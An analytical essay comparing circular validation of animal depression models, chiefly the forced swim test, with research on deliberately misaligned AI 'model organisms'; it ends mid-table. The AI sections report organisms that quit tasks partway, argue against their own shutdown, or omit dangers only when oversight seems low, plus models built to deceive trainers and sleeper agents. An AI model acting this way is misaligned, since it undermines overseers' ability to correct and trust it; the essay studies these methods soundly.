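# Circular validation by known treatments in depression models and in deliberately misaligned AI models

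## Depression tests, antidepressant drugs and deliberately misaligned AI models

Drug research has relied for about half a century on animal models of depression, which critics fault for circular validation. A depression model is an animal that researchers have put into a state meant to resemble human depression, or the procedure that puts it there. Researchers commonly accepted such a model because existing antidepressants reversed the animal's behaviour, and then used it to choose new antidepressants. The critics object that researchers who use a model accepted on those grounds will tend to find more drugs of the same kind. The same doubt could apply to a newer practice in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, in which researchers deliberately train AI models to misbehave so that they can study them, then test on them the methods that developers already use to make models behave.

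### Two drugs found by chance

The first two antidepressants came out of work on other diseases. In the early 1950s, clinicians noticed euphoria, better sleep and better appetite in patients taking the tuberculosis drug iproniazid, according to *How three different theories of depression converge at inflammation*. The review *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* also lists more energy, more interest in company and occasional over-excitement. By 1958 doctors were prescribing iproniazid off-label for depression.

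Imipramine has a similar history. *The Large Action of Chlorpromazine* recounts that chemists made it hoping for another drug like chlorpromazine, an early antipsychotic. It did little for psychosis but relieved depression, and the psychiatrist Roland Kuhn presented it to the profession in 1957. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1959.

Both drugs act on the monoamines, small molecules that nerve cells use to signal to one another. The relevant ones here are serotonin, noradrenaline and dopamine. A nerve cell releases them into the narrow gap between itself and the next cell, and the signal ends when the first cell takes them back up or an enzyme called monoamine oxidase breaks them down. Iproniazid blocks this enzyme. *Monoaminergic and Histaminergic Strategies and Treatments in Brain Diseases* reports that Zeller and Barsky identified this action and that later work in rodents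 found raised serotonin in the brain after treatment. Imipramine blocks the reuptake of noradrenaline and serotonin. Both drugs therefore leave more monoamine in the gap, and this shared effect contributed to the monoamine hypothesis, the theory that too little monoamine signalling causes depression. Most established antidepressants are monoamine drugs, meaning drugs that raise monoamine signalling.

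The new drugs worked, but López-Muñoz, D'Ocón and colleagues (2025), in *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, describe problems of safety and tolerability in both families. Imipramine and its chemical relatives, the tricyclics, could damage the heart. They also caused effects such as dry mouth and blurred vision by interfering with acetylcholine, another chemical messenger. Drug companies therefore wanted a drug that did what imipramine did with less harm.

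Drug companies had no quick way to recognise a new antidepressant. Clinicians had found the first ones by watching patients, and *The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology* claims that every fundamentally new class of psychiatric drug began this way. But a company cannot plan around lucky observations or give every candidate drug to patients. Antidepressants take weeks to lift mood, and chemists can produce variants much faster than clinics can try them. The series of compounds that yielded fluoxetine (Prozac) in 1972, for example, had 55 members. A company could instead use a screening test, a procedure that only picks out promising drugs and involves no claim that the animal is depressed.

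### The forced swim test

The best-known procedure of this sort is the forced swim test, which Roger Porsolt and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. The experimenter puts a rat or mouse in water it cannot escape and measures how long it stays immobile.

The apparatus is a tall plastic or glass cylinder. *Engaging Gut‐to‐Brain Signalling to Treat Alcohol Use Disorder* gives a present-day protocol for rats, with a cylinder of 45 by 20 centimetres and about 30 centimetres of water at 23 to 25 °C. At that depth the rat cannot climb out or stand on the bottom.

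Rats go through two sessions. On the first day, the rat spends 15 minutes in the water. It paddles vigorously at first, then stops trying to get out and floats upright, moving only enough to keep its head above the surface. The experimenter dries it and returns it to its cage. About 24 hours later, the rat goes back into the cylinder for five minutes, and only this second session counts as the test. *Monoamines, BDNF, Dehydroepiandrosterone, DHEA-Sulfate, and Childhood Depression* explains that the first session is included because rats are more immobile when they return to the water than they were at the start. That gives a drug plenty of immobility to reduce. Mice usually get a single session.

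Between the two sessions, the experimenter injects some of the rats with the drug and the others with the same fluid without the drug. A camera records the five minutes, and an observer adds up the time each rat spends immobile. In *Divergent anomaly in mesocorticolimbic dopaminergic circuits*, two observers scored the rats without knowing which treatment each had received. If the drugged rats float for less time than the others, the drug passes this two-day test, which substitutes for weeks of clinical testing.

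A drug that doesn't treat depression could still pass the test by making the animal restless. Amphetamine, for example, would keep a rat moving in water or out of it. *Behavioural despair in rats* (1978) therefore also measured how much the animals moved about in an open arena. Several clinically effective antidepressants reduced immobility in the cylinder at doses that made the rats less active in the arena, whereas stimulants reduced immobility only at doses that raised general activity. Anxiety drugs had no effect on immobility, and antipsychotics increased it. Electroconvulsive shock, which psychiatrists also use against severe depression, reduced immobility, as did depriving the rats of dreaming sleep or giving them more interesting surroundings.

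Iprindole and mianserin, two antidepressants that the older laboratory tests had failed to detect, also shortened immobility. This suggested that the method might find antidepressants that would otherwise go unnoticed. The group further concluded that a floating rat is in a state of lowered mood, which is a much larger claim than that the test sorts drugs well. Accepting the claim about mood means treating the forced swim test as a depression model. Many pharmacologists now decline to go that far and call the same procedure a test of antidepressant activity, which makes it a screening test.

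### Three kinds of validity

Researchers need some reason to believe that what happens in a model will also happen in the thing it represents. In psychiatry, they usually group these reasons into three types, which the psychologist Paul Willner set out in 1984 as criteria for depression models.

- **Face validity** is how far a model outwardly resembles the condition: rats that have lived through weeks of mild, unpredictable stress lose their preference for sugar water, much as depressed people lose pleasure in things they used to enjoy.
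- **Construct validity** is how well a model rests on a sound theory of the condition, including its cause and mechanism: the same stress procedure has some claim to it, because prolonged stress is a known risk factor for depression in people.
- **Predictive validity** is how well results in a model predict results in the condition, though depression researchers have often meant by it only that known antidepressants work in the model, as imipramine does in the forced swim test.

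Predictive validity, in its full sense, requires a model to get right something its makers did not already know. The field's everyday use of the term is looser, and counts a demonstration that imipramine reduces immobility even though imipramine was already known to be an antidepressant.

Construct validity would be the natural safeguard, but it is the hardest of the three to establish for depression because the causes of the disorder are not settled. Researchers therefore rely on what they can observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes this as normal practice in medical research with animals, in which scientists choose an animal more for its symptoms than for the origin of its illness, and similar behaviour can justify the choice even when the cause is unknown. An animal's response to an established drug is also observable, and it is convenient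 to measure.

### How developers train an AI model to behave

The AI models discussed here are mostly language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, and everything the model can do depends on them. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training by adjusting them a little at a time so that the model makes fewer mistakes on its training examples.

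The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how AI models are trained in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general knowledge and fluency from an enormous body of text. It can then write, but it has not yet been trained to be helpful or to refuse dangerous requests. Developers then train it further to shape its conduct. The part of this training that aims at acceptable behaviour is called safety training, and it relies largely on three methods.

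Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest of them. Developers collect example requests paired with the replies they want, and continue training the model on these examples. This adjusts the weights so that similar replies become more probable.

Reinforcement learning from feedback does not need example answers. The model produces its own replies, each reply gets a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. People could do all the scoring, but human ratings are expensive, slow and inconsistent, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores replies in bulk. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this type, first went through supervised fine-tuning to give it a reasonable starting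 point. Developers can also collect new human ratings as the main model improves and use them to update the reward model.

In adversarial training, testers or other programs search for requests that make the model misbehave, and developers then train the model to give acceptable replies to those requests. This method can correct only the failures that the search finds.

In all three methods, a developer rewards or corrects the model's replies, and the algorithm changes the weights in whatever way improves them. If bad replies stop, the training may have removed whatever produced them, or the model may have learned to withhold them in situations like those in training. The replies collected during training look the same in both cases.

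### Misalignment organisms

A misalignment organism is an AI model that researchers have deliberately trained or prompted to show an unwanted disposition so that they can study it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives the narrower definition usual among researchers who use such models to test tools for looking inside a network: a language model deliberately fine-tuned to exhibit specific behaviours. The name comes from biology, where a model organism is a species, such as the mouse or the fruit fly, that laboratories study intensively to learn about other species. The term doesn't fit exactly, because a model with an installed fault is less like the mouse as a species than like a particular mouse in which someone has induced a disease, which is also what a depression model is. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher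 at the AI company Anthropic, also likened the work to mouse studies in which scientists create a disease in the laboratory to understand it.

The experiments in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used five organisms, all made from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model. One stops partway through a list of tasks, after roughly 25 to 60 per cent of them. Another argues against shutting down or replacing an AI system and presents self-preservation as a practical concern. A third answers practical questions without mentioning a danger that the user has just described. Each fault appears only when the model's standing instructions suggest that oversight is low. The team also trained a control for each organism on the same user requests but with only well-behaved replies, so that a difference between the two can be attributed to the installed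 fault. The control serves the same purpose as the rat that receives an injection without the drug.

In 2023, *Model organisms of misalignment*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, made the first sustained case for deliberately building misaligned AI models. The researchers were most worried about AI systems deceiving the people who train them, and they had almost no strong evidence for or against such failures. Deception of this kind requires several abilities at once, including some grasp of the model's own situation and the capacity to reason about deceiving others. Waiting for it to appear in a finished product seemed unwise, so they planned to produce the components separately, in settings of varying realism, and eventually combine them into a full demonstration. Researchers could then vary the training conditions to find out what causes the failure, and test remedies on a model they knew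 to be faulty because they had made it so.

That last use involves safety training, and the 2023 post includes a thought experiment about it. Suppose researchers build many models that behave well during training but pursue another goal once in use, and reinforcement learning from human feedback removes the deception from all of them. The post counts this as evidence that such behaviour is unlikely to arise in practice. The post treats this outcome as unlikely and mentions early results pointing the other way. Still, the argument uses the response of deliberately misaligned models to a current treatment to draw a conclusion about models that nobody has built to misbehave. Unwanted behaviour that arises in ordinary training, without anyone having installed it for study, is called natural misalignment.

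How closely a model organism must resemble natural misalignment depends on its purpose. In *Three types of model organism*, Francis Rhys Ward distinguishes organisms that serve as a worst case from those built to learn how a real misaligned model would behave. A worst case only needs to be harder to fix than real misalignment, so that a fix that works on it should also work in practice. Ward's examples include sleeper agents, which are used to stress-test safety training. An organism built to learn about real misaligned models must resemble them, or the lessons will not carry over. Ward would want to see the same behaviour in several organisms built by independent methods before trusting it. In his third type, researchers make a modest change to ordinary training and watch whether misbehaviour emerges. These organisms come closest to natural misalignment.

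Wang and colleagues note that testing tools on a deliberately misaligned model presupposes that it is representative enough of the models people actually use. Depression researchers have long made a similar assumption about their rats, often mainly because the rats responded to imipramine and its successors. AI researchers could come to trust misaligned models in the same way, because those models respond to today's safety training. If researchers trust a model because today's treatments work on it, what can they learn from it about other kinds of treatment, or about the cause of the condition?

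## Validating a model by its response to known drugs

By the early 1980s researchers had at least eighteen models of depression, and Willner (1984) evaluated them all in *The validity of animal models of depression*. Most of the models came from observing how antidepressants interact with other drugs, and Willner found little of psychological interest in them.

In 1969 McKinney and Bunney had proposed that such models be judged by how closely they resemble the human condition in cause, biochemistry, symptoms and response to treatment. Willner refused to use cause or biochemistry, because researchers were still investigating and speculating about both. Accepting a model because its biochemistry matched that of depression would mean assuming an answer to a question the model was meant to help answer.

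That left symptoms and treatment, and in practice much of the case for a model rested on treatment.

### Willner's tests of prediction

Willner judged a model's predictive validity by five questions:

1. Does it pick out antidepressant treatments?
2. Do the treatments it picks out include pharmacologically different types?
3. Does it avoid missing any treatment that works?
4. Does it avoid passing drugs that are not antidepressants?
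5. Are the drugs that are potent in the model also potent in patients?

All five compare the model with what doctors already know about drugs, and sometimes doctors don't know enough. For example, rats reared alone become overactive, and the antihistamine cyproheptadine reduced their activity to the level of rats reared in groups. Apparently nobody had tried cyproheptadine on depressed patients, so nobody could tell whether the model's result was wrong.

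The fifth question concerns potency. A more potent drug works at a smaller dose. Willner ranked antidepressants by their usual daily dose in patients, from salbutamol at 3 to 6 milligrams up to bupropion and trazodone at 300 to 600. Where the published data allowed, he compared this ranking with the drugs' potency in the animals, using Spearman's rank correlation. The coefficient is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If no drugs tie, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1), where n is the number of drugs and d is the difference between a drug's two ranks. If two rankings of five drugs differ only in the order of two adjacent drugs, the coefficient is 0.9.

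Antidepressants are hard to use in this calculation because their clinical doses are so similar. Antipsychotic doses span a thousandfold range, but every antidepressant on Willner's list except salbutamol worked at between 40 and 400 milligrams, so small errors can easily change their order. He thought that tranylcypromine should at least be more potent than trazodone, with the tricyclics in between.

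He also set five criteria for face validity. A model should resemble depression in several ways, and the features it reproduces should be specific to depression and occur together in some group of patients. The animals should not show features that patients lack. Antidepressants should work only after repeated doses, or work better then, as they do in patients. The response to known drugs therefore also counts toward face validity, which otherwise concerns resemblance to depression.

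To assess construct validity, Willner asked whether the animal's behaviour and the matching feature of depression each had a clear interpretation, whether the two were homologous (similar in origin as well as appearance), and whether both evidence and theory had established a link between that feature and depression. He had little confidence in the available theories.

A model could earn up to three points for each kind of validity, for a maximum of nine. Chronic stress and a group of procedures in which rats work for electrical stimulation of their own brains got the highest score, five. Willner warned that the scales were ad hoc.

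### Reserpine reversal

Reserpine reversal, the earliest depression model, dates from 1960. The drug reserpine drains nerve cells of their stored monoamines. An animal that receives it closes its eyes, grows cold and stays motionless. The experimenter gives an antidepressant before the reserpine and checks whether the animal keeps its eyes open and stays warm.

Tricyclics and monoamine oxidase inhibitors both counteracted reserpine in this way, while antipsychotics strengthened its effects. This gave pharmacologists their first clear way to tell tricyclics from antipsychotics in animals, and reserpine reversal became a popular screening test. Petit-Demouliere, Chenu and Bourin (2005), in *Forced swimming test in mice*, credit the test with leading to desipramine, an antidepressant closely related to imipramine.

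Reserpine reversal did much worse on Willner's questions. It missed mianserin and trazodone, two newer antidepressants that differ in structure from the older families, and gave positive results for stimulants, antihistamines, beta blockers and LSD. From two sets of published data, Willner calculated rank correlations of 0.48 and 0.43 between potency in the test and clinical potency. Both were in the right direction, but neither was statistically significant (P > 0.1). If the two rankings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong more than one time in ten.

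The drugs that reserpine reversal missed are more informative than the correlations. Researchers had validated the test with tricyclics and monoamine oxidase inhibitors, and it continued to detect drugs of those types. It failed to detect mianserin and trazodone, which were in effect unplanned held-out treatments, meaning treatments of a different kind that played no part in the validation.

Willner gave the reserpine model no points. Antidepressants often corrected the animals' physical signs without restoring normal behaviour, and animals that did wake from the stupor spent hours sniffing and walking forward without pausing. The antidepressant also had to be given before the reserpine, whereas doctors treat people who are already depressed.

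### The forced swim test

According to Petit-Demouliere and colleagues, the forced swim test began by accident when Porsolt's group was studying how rats learn their way through a water maze. Most rats found the exit within ten minutes, but some stopped struggling and floated.

In 1977 the group published a version for mice. An hour after a single injection, each mouse spent six minutes in a cylinder 10 centimetres across, holding 6 centimetres of water. The observers ignored the first two minutes, when mice rarely stop swimming, and timed immobility over the last four. Every antidepressant in a large range reduced immobility. So did electroconvulsive shock and REM sleep deprivation, which helps answer Willner's second question, because neither is a drug.

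The open-arena comparison in *Behavioural despair in rats*, published a year later, separated antidepressants from stimulants. But it requires a second experiment, which a laboratory that only times floating will not have done.

Willner's review had more results to draw on by then. He listed sixteen drugs that delayed immobility: five tricyclics, five monoamine oxidase inhibitors and six newer compounds, including mianserin. The correlation with clinical potency was 0.58 (P < 0.05), the only significant one among the models in the review. This success is modest, since squaring 0.58 gives about 0.34, meaning that one ranking accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the other. Reserpine reversal's correlation of 0.48 was not significant, but it was not much lower, and significance depends on the number of drugs as well as on the size of the coefficient.

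The test missed clomipramine, trazodone and salbutamol in rats. Clomipramine did work in mice, and Willner suggested that rats metabolise it differently. He considered whether the trazodone dose had been too low or the salbutamol dose too high, but thought both explanations unlikely. The negative result for salbutamol, an asthma drug, may have been correct, since Willner noted elsewhere in the review that researchers were still investigating whether it relieved depression.

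False positives were a bigger problem. Stimulants, antihistamines, convulsants, opiates, the barbiturate pentobarbital and anticholinergics (drugs that block the messenger acetylcholine) all reduced immobility. Kitada and colleagues had found in 1981 that a longer session could separate stimulants and anticholinergics from antidepressants. They also found that repeated dosing strengthened the effect of antidepressants but eliminated that of an antihistamine. Willner thought the longer session might remove many of the false positives, but nobody had yet shown how generally it worked.

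In a later survey of the mouse literature, published in 1988, Borsini and Meli counted a drug as active if it cut immobility by at least 20 per cent. By that rule 94 per cent of antidepressants were active, but so were 83 per cent of the classes of drug they examined. One figure counts drugs and the other counts classes, so they can't be combined into an error rate. Even so, if most kinds of drug can reduce immobility, a reduction alone is weak evidence that a compound is an antidepressant.

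Petit-Demouliere and colleagues, who report these figures, attribute much of the overlap to experimental method. Some laboratories had changed the scoring or used automatic devices, and a separate measurement of general activity would have identified the stimulants. They still conclude that the test has strong predictive validity. The test's record of detecting antidepressants supports that conclusion, but the conclusion depends on measuring activity separately to rule out other drugs.

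### A model or a screening test

In 1977, Porsolt's group described the procedure both as a method for inducing a depressed state in mice and as a primary screening test for antidepressants. These claims need different evidence. To support the second, it is enough to show that antidepressants change the animals' behaviour, whatever that behaviour is, and that other drugs mostly don't.

One procedure in Willner's review measures a behaviour that has little to do with depression. Some laboratory rats kill mice, and imipramine, other tricyclics, monoamine oxidase inhibitors and electroconvulsive shock all stop them. The procedure does not depend on the rats being depressed. If antidepressants reliably stopped the killing and other drugs did not, a company could still use it to screen compounds. But stimulants and some antihistamines also stopped the killing, and Willner rated the procedure's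 predictive validity as only moderate.

Dopa potentiation is a clearer case of a test that people could mistake for a model. The body makes dopamine and noradrenaline from dopa. The experimenter gives an animal a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, so that the newly made monoamines are not broken down, and then gives it dopa. The animal's hair stands on end, and it becomes active, irritable and aggressive. Giving tricyclics beforehand strengthens these effects.

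Willner called the procedure an assay for "me-too" drugs that stimulate noradrenaline signalling and said it should not count as a depression model. A "me-too" drug does much the same thing as an existing one. The test cannot detect monoamine oxidase inhibitors because every animal has already been given one. It also missed mianserin and trazodone, as reserpine reversal had. It detects some antidepressants because they share the chemical effect it measures.

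Willner made a similar point about 5-HTP, which the body converts to serotonin. Rats given 5-HTP work less hard for milk. Several antidepressants reduced this effect, but another, fluoxetine, increased it, and the drug that blocked it most potently was methysergide, which is not known to relieve depression. Researchers had designed the procedure to study how drugs affect serotonin, and Willner thought it useful for that. He included it in the review as an example of a drug assay that people sometimes mistake for an animal model.

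Willner noted that a procedure can be a poor model of depression and still be a suitable screening test, because models and screening tests have to meet different criteria. His criticisms of reserpine reversal therefore concern its value as a model.

The forced swim test qualifies as a depression model only if floating reflects a depression-like state. Porsolt and his colleagues interpreted floating as despair, a state in which the animal has given up hope of escape. If they were right, rats that can escape should float less. O'Neill and Valentino tested this in 1982 by lowering a ladder into the water at the end of each three-minute trial. Their rats floated just as much as rats that never got a ladder. Willner doubted that the experiment settled the question, since the rats had no way out for most of each trial. But he also found little evidence that forced swimming made rats worse at later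 escape tasks, whereas the inescapable electric shocks used in other models did. He concluded that the test could not yet claim construct validity.

Petit-Demouliere and colleagues describe alternative proposals that the floating animal is saving energy or coping sensibly with a situation it can't change. They also cite a 1990 review by West, who no longer accepted the procedure as a valid model of depression but thought it could still help researchers understand antidepressant treatments.

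Researchers have continued to confuse the two uses. Clare Stanford, a pharmacologist at University College London, complained in *Confusing preclinical (predictive) drug screens with animal 'models' of psychiatric disorders* (Stanford, 2017) that the confusion was undermining confidence in behavioural neuroscience. But Rozenbaum (2021), in *Researching new antidepressants with swimming mice*, also quotes her as saying that drug companies would almost certainly not be interested in a new molecule that didn't prolong swimming. A company can reject a compound on this basis without believing that the mice were depressed.

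Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) reports that the test is no longer considered a suitable model of human depression. It also raises a separate problem, the test's accuracy as a drug screen.

### A broader sense of predictive validity

Willner's five questions are all about treatments. Geyer and Markou, in *The Role of Preclinical Models in the Development of Psychotropic Drugs*, define predictive validity more broadly, as the ability to make accurate predictions about the human condition from the model. Predicting which drugs will be useful is only one example. The definition also covers anything else that changes the model and the illness in the same way, such as a type of stress that brings on both.

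A procedure called drug discrimination shows how one of the two senses can apply without the other. Before each session, the experimenter gives a rat either an established drug or plain fluid, and the rat must press whichever of two levers matches what it received. With enough training, it learns to tell them apart by how the drug makes it feel. The experimenter then gives it a new compound. If the rat presses the drug lever, the compound probably feels like the established drug.

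Suppose the established drug is an antidepressant, and the rats also choose the drug lever for other effective antidepressants and for nothing else. The procedure would then identify useful drugs, so it would have predictive validity in the narrow sense. But we would learn nothing about depression from it, because the rats are not ill and their choice of lever does not correspond to any symptom. Geyer and Markou add that such a procedure can't show whether a new drug will have fewer side effects than the old one or help patients whom the old one failed, though it can show that the new drug is more potent.

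Willner's requirement that a model respond to pharmacologically different types of antidepressant gives some protection, because a rat trained to recognise imipramine may well not recognise a drug that acts differently. The requirement would not help in a field where nearly all effective drugs act alike.

The forced swim test has its own difficulty with the broad sense, because rats respond within a day of the first injection, while patients usually wait weeks. In partial defence of the test, Geyer and Markou note that experimenters often give animals a first dose far higher than a person could tolerate, which might make the drug work sooner. In one set of experiments, low doses that did nothing when given once did reduce immobility after repeated treatment. Patients may also improve slightly at the start in ways that clinical trials are too coarse to detect.

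The evidence on mice is mixed. Petit-Demouliere and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Dulawa and colleagues in which mice drank fluoxetine in their water. The drug had an effect after 24 days but not after four, which fits the delay in patients quite well. However, another laboratory, using a different strain and the standard method, got an effect from a single injection. If the delay depends on the strain or method, the forced swim test gives researchers little basis for predicting how quickly a new drug will work in people.

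The standard forced swim test also uses rats that are healthy until they enter the water. Geyer and Markou point out that fluoxetine does not lift the mood of healthy people, even after long treatment, and that a drug may work differently in a disturbed brain than in a normal one. Researchers might therefore identify antidepressants correctly by testing healthy animals and still learn little about the illness.

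This disagreement is partly about labels. Petit-Demouliere and colleagues observe that Willner, writing later with Mitchell, would class much of what Geyer and Markou include in their broader definition of predictive validity as construct validity. The labels still cause confusion, because a reader told only that a model has predictive validity can't tell whether its predictions have held for drugs or for depression.

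Drug withdrawal is an example of validation in the broader sense. Rats that stop receiving stimulants need stronger electrical stimulation of the brain before they find it rewarding, and they make less effort to get sugar. People who stop using such drugs also lose interest in things they used to enjoy. Antidepressants reverse the loss in both species, and they typically don't change the response to brain stimulation in rats that have not been through withdrawal or stress. The model therefore matches the human condition in its cause and one of its symptoms, as well as its response to drugs. Geyer and Markou caution that nobody knows whether the same process occurs in depressed people who have never abused drugs.

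## When validation by known treatments is circular

In 2010 several of the largest drug companies stopped looking for new antidepressants. In *The failure of the antidepressant drug discovery process is systemic*, Hendrie and Pickles (2013) treated the industry's retreat as a sign of "catastrophic systems failure" and blamed much of that failure on a logical flaw in the use of animal models. The *Journal of Psychopharmacology* published the article with replies. Hendrie and Pickles later restated their case for general readers in The Conversation, in *Why Big Pharma is not addressing the failure of antidepressants*. There they listed GSK, AstraZeneca, Pfizer, Merck and Sanofi among the companies that withdrew, and wrote that the only real improvement in the drugs in about sixty years had been fewer side effects.

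Their explanation can be set out in four steps:

1. Researchers accept a procedure as a depression model because existing antidepressants change the animals' behaviour.
2. They accept a new compound as a likely antidepressant because it changes the behaviour in the same way.
3. The compounds that get through are therefore variants of the existing drugs.
4. Researchers use the successful ones to check the next procedure, and the process repeats itself.

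Hardly anyone disputes how researchers chose the early models. *Delivering a new generation of translational animal models for depression research* (2025), a sympathetic history, also reports that researchers validated them by their response to known antidepressants. Clare Stanford, describing how companies use the forced swim test, calls it a "gateway" in *Mouse in a forced swim test*, a page from Understanding Animal Research, a British organisation that explains the use of animals in science.

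Borsini, at the Italian drug company Sigma-tau, had already made the charge of circularity in *Models for depression in drug screening and preclinical studies* (2012), using the word "tautology" for validating models only with drugs known to work. Some years earlier, Frazer and Morilak had remarked in *What should animal models of depression model?* that most models with predictive validity seemed designed to detect existing drugs or "me-too" drugs.

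The weak point is step 3. Suppose a hospital checks a new blood test for infection only on patients with pneumonia, and the test detects all of them. The hospital can't tell from these patients whether the test detects infection in general or something peculiar to pneumonia, so it can't conclude that the test will miss kidney infections. Hendrie and Pickles likewise need a further premise, that the models respond to something peculiar to the old drugs and not to whatever relieves depression. The obvious candidate is raised monoamine signalling, which most established antidepressants cause. But validation with those drugs can't show whether the models respond only to drugs that raise monoamine signalling or to antidepressants of every kind.

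### Logic, bias and theory

The charge of circularity combines a claim about logic, a claim about bias and a claim about theory, and each would be true under different conditions.

The claim about logic is that researchers use the same fact twice, first as a reason to trust the model and then as a finding from it. The reasoning would be fully circular if the model and the drugs were each the only evidence for the other. But marketed drugs also have evidence from patients. Borsini counts a compound as an antidepressant only after placebo-controlled, double-blind trials in patients, and regulators license drugs based on such trials.

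The trials, however, can catch only the models' false positives, which are compounds that worked in animals but do nothing for patients. Companies drop compounds that fail in animals, so the trials can't show whether any of those would have helped patients.

Much laboratory research never leads to a trial, and its validation can become circular. Hales, Stuart and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling cognitive affective biases in major depressive disorder using rodents*, point out that researchers often depend on a test of depression-like behaviour to show that a model has worked. For example, a laboratory might stress mice for several weeks and conclude that they are depressed because they float for longer in the forced swim test. If the laboratory reads floating as depression only because antidepressants shorten it, then finding that an antidepressant makes the stressed mice float less is very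 little evidence that they were depressed.

The claim about bias is that the models detect drugs that work like the old ones more readily than equally good drugs that work in other ways. This claim requires evidence that the models have this bias and that companies act on it, since neither follows from how researchers validated the models. A test checked only with monoamine drugs might happen to detect everything that relieves depression, and one checked with a wide mixture of drugs might still miss some that work.

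Frazer and Morilak give the example of brain-derived neurotrophic factor (BDNF), a protein that supports the growth and survival of nerve cells. Some researchers think antidepressants work by raising it. Rats given BDNF directly spent less time immobile in the forced swim test within three days. Standard antidepressants also shorten immobility within about a day, but they raise BDNF in the rat brain only after two or three weeks, if at all. They must therefore shorten immobility by some other route.

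So a drug may pass the test by a mechanism unrelated to how it helps patients, which makes the test less reliable for finding out how antidepressants work. But the test also responded to BDNF, a substance quite unlike the drugs used to validate it. If BDNF also helped depressed people, the test would have found a new kind of treatment. Nobody knew whether it would, so Frazer and Morilak could say only that the test might be useful if it did.

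The drugs' success in animals is said to have supported the monoamine hypothesis. If it did, researchers must have inferred from "raising monoamines reverses the behaviour" that "too little monoamine causes the behaviour, and causes depression". That inference can be wrong even when the test is excellent at finding drugs. *Animal models of depression* also objects that anyone who infers the cause of an illness from apparent responses to treatment will overestimate how well existing treatments work.

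In their article for general readers, Hendrie and Pickles write that the monoamine hypothesis was incorrect and that a drug discovery process built around it was equally flawed. They treat these as one claim, but either could be true without the other. Porsolt's group did not need the monoamine hypothesis to notice that rats stop swimming, whereas reserpine reversal depends directly on draining monoamines. A biased test also would not make any other theory of depression more likely, so Hendrie and Pickles need separate evidence for the theory they propose in the same article, in which inflammatory substances flood the third ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, and produce the hunched posture and social withdrawal seen in depressed people.

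### The replies and the rejoinder

Emma Robinson, a pharmacologist at the University of Bristol who co-wrote the 2014 review by Hales and colleagues, replied to Hendrie and Pickles in the journal. She said the procedures are tests of efficacy and that relying on known therapies may be a necessary evil.

The second part of her answer is hard to avoid, because checking any test requires cases in which the right answer is already known. Doctors diagnose depression by interview, and Borsini found no agreed biological marker of the illness or of resistance to treatment, so drugs that have worked in trials provide some of the few known cases. But Robinson's own review acknowledges drawbacks to relying on them. It notes that researchers used typical monoamine drugs to first validate the forced swim test and a similar test in which they hang a mouse by its tail, and that critics think both tests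 have limited validity for drugs with other targets.

Stanford replied that a screening test does not need to resemble depression. That is true for a company that only wants to sort compounds, but it doesn't answer the complaint about bias, because a test's resemblance to depression doesn't determine how many kinds of antidepressant it can detect.

Stanford defends the forced swim test but rejects the monoamine hypothesis, which the test supposedly supported. In comments that the Science Media Centre collected on a different dispute, she called it a mistake to assume that antidepressants reverse the abnormality that causes depression, and said that the low-serotonin theory had died many years ago.

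Hendrie and Pickles responded that researchers should drop predictive validity altogether. If they mean the term in the field's looser, everyday sense, there is a good case for no longer treating it as the decisive qualification. But a model with predictive validity in the full sense is not open to the charge of circularity, and dropping that requirement would remove the best way to detect the fault they criticize.

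They would instead use more suitable species and build models on a thorough understanding of how depressed patients behave. This approach relies heavily on face validity, and Porsolt's reading of floating as despair shows how easily researchers can see a human state in an animal's posture. Even a model based on much better observation would eventually need some test of whether it was right.

Borsini would still use current antidepressants, but to find animals that don't respond to them, as many patients don't. He would then test new compounds on those animals. Because only some people become depressed under stress, he also prefers procedures that affect only some animals, such as certain versions of learned helplessness, in which animals given inescapable shocks later fail to escape ones they could avoid. A model built on animals that don't respond to existing drugs could not have the usual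 bias towards drugs that work the same way.

An animal model of drug-resistant depression would have a different weakness. If the old drugs are supposed to fail, a laboratory can't easily distinguish an animal with drug-resistant depression from one with an unrelated problem that no antidepressant should relieve. Electroconvulsive therapy might help, because doctors use it mainly when drugs have failed. Animals that resisted the drugs but responded to electroconvulsive therapy would at least share that pattern with some patients.

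The claim that the process could only ever return variants of the old drugs is unsupported, because it depends on the unproven premise in step 3. It is also hard to reconcile with another explanation of the industry's trouble. Holsboer (2014), in *Redesigning antidepressant drug discovery*, says that companies stopped mainly because novel, specific drugs had failed to show efficacy in studies. If so, novel compounds were being tested in patients. Holsboer mainly blames the lack of gene tests and biomarkers that would tell doctors which patients a drug suits, though he too thinks companies put too much emphasis on animal models.

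A narrower logical point still holds. If researchers accepted a model because it gave correct results for certain drugs, those results are no evidence that it will detect a different kind of drug. The claim about bias remains open, since none of the replies refutes it and only the drug record can settle it.

### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule gives how much different results should change someone's confidence in a test. All the numbers below are invented.

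A hypothetical screening test detects either whatever relieves depression (hypothesis A) or raised monoamine signalling (hypothesis B). Under A, a drug passes with probability 0.9 if it relieves depression and 0.1 if it does not. Under B, a drug passes with probability 0.9 if it raises monoamines and 0.2 if it does not.

The evidence ratio for A over B is the probability of a result under A divided by its probability under B. Multiplying the odds on A before the result by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A researcher with no initial preference starts with odds of 1 to 1.

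The researcher now tests ten established monoamine antidepressants, and all ten pass. If the results are independent, the probability of this is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, under both A and B. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the researcher is as unsure as before, and testing a hundred more drugs of this kind would not help distinguish A from B.

The table gives the effect of different results on a researcher who begins at 50 per cent each time.

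| Result | Probability under A | Probability under B | Evidence ratio | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
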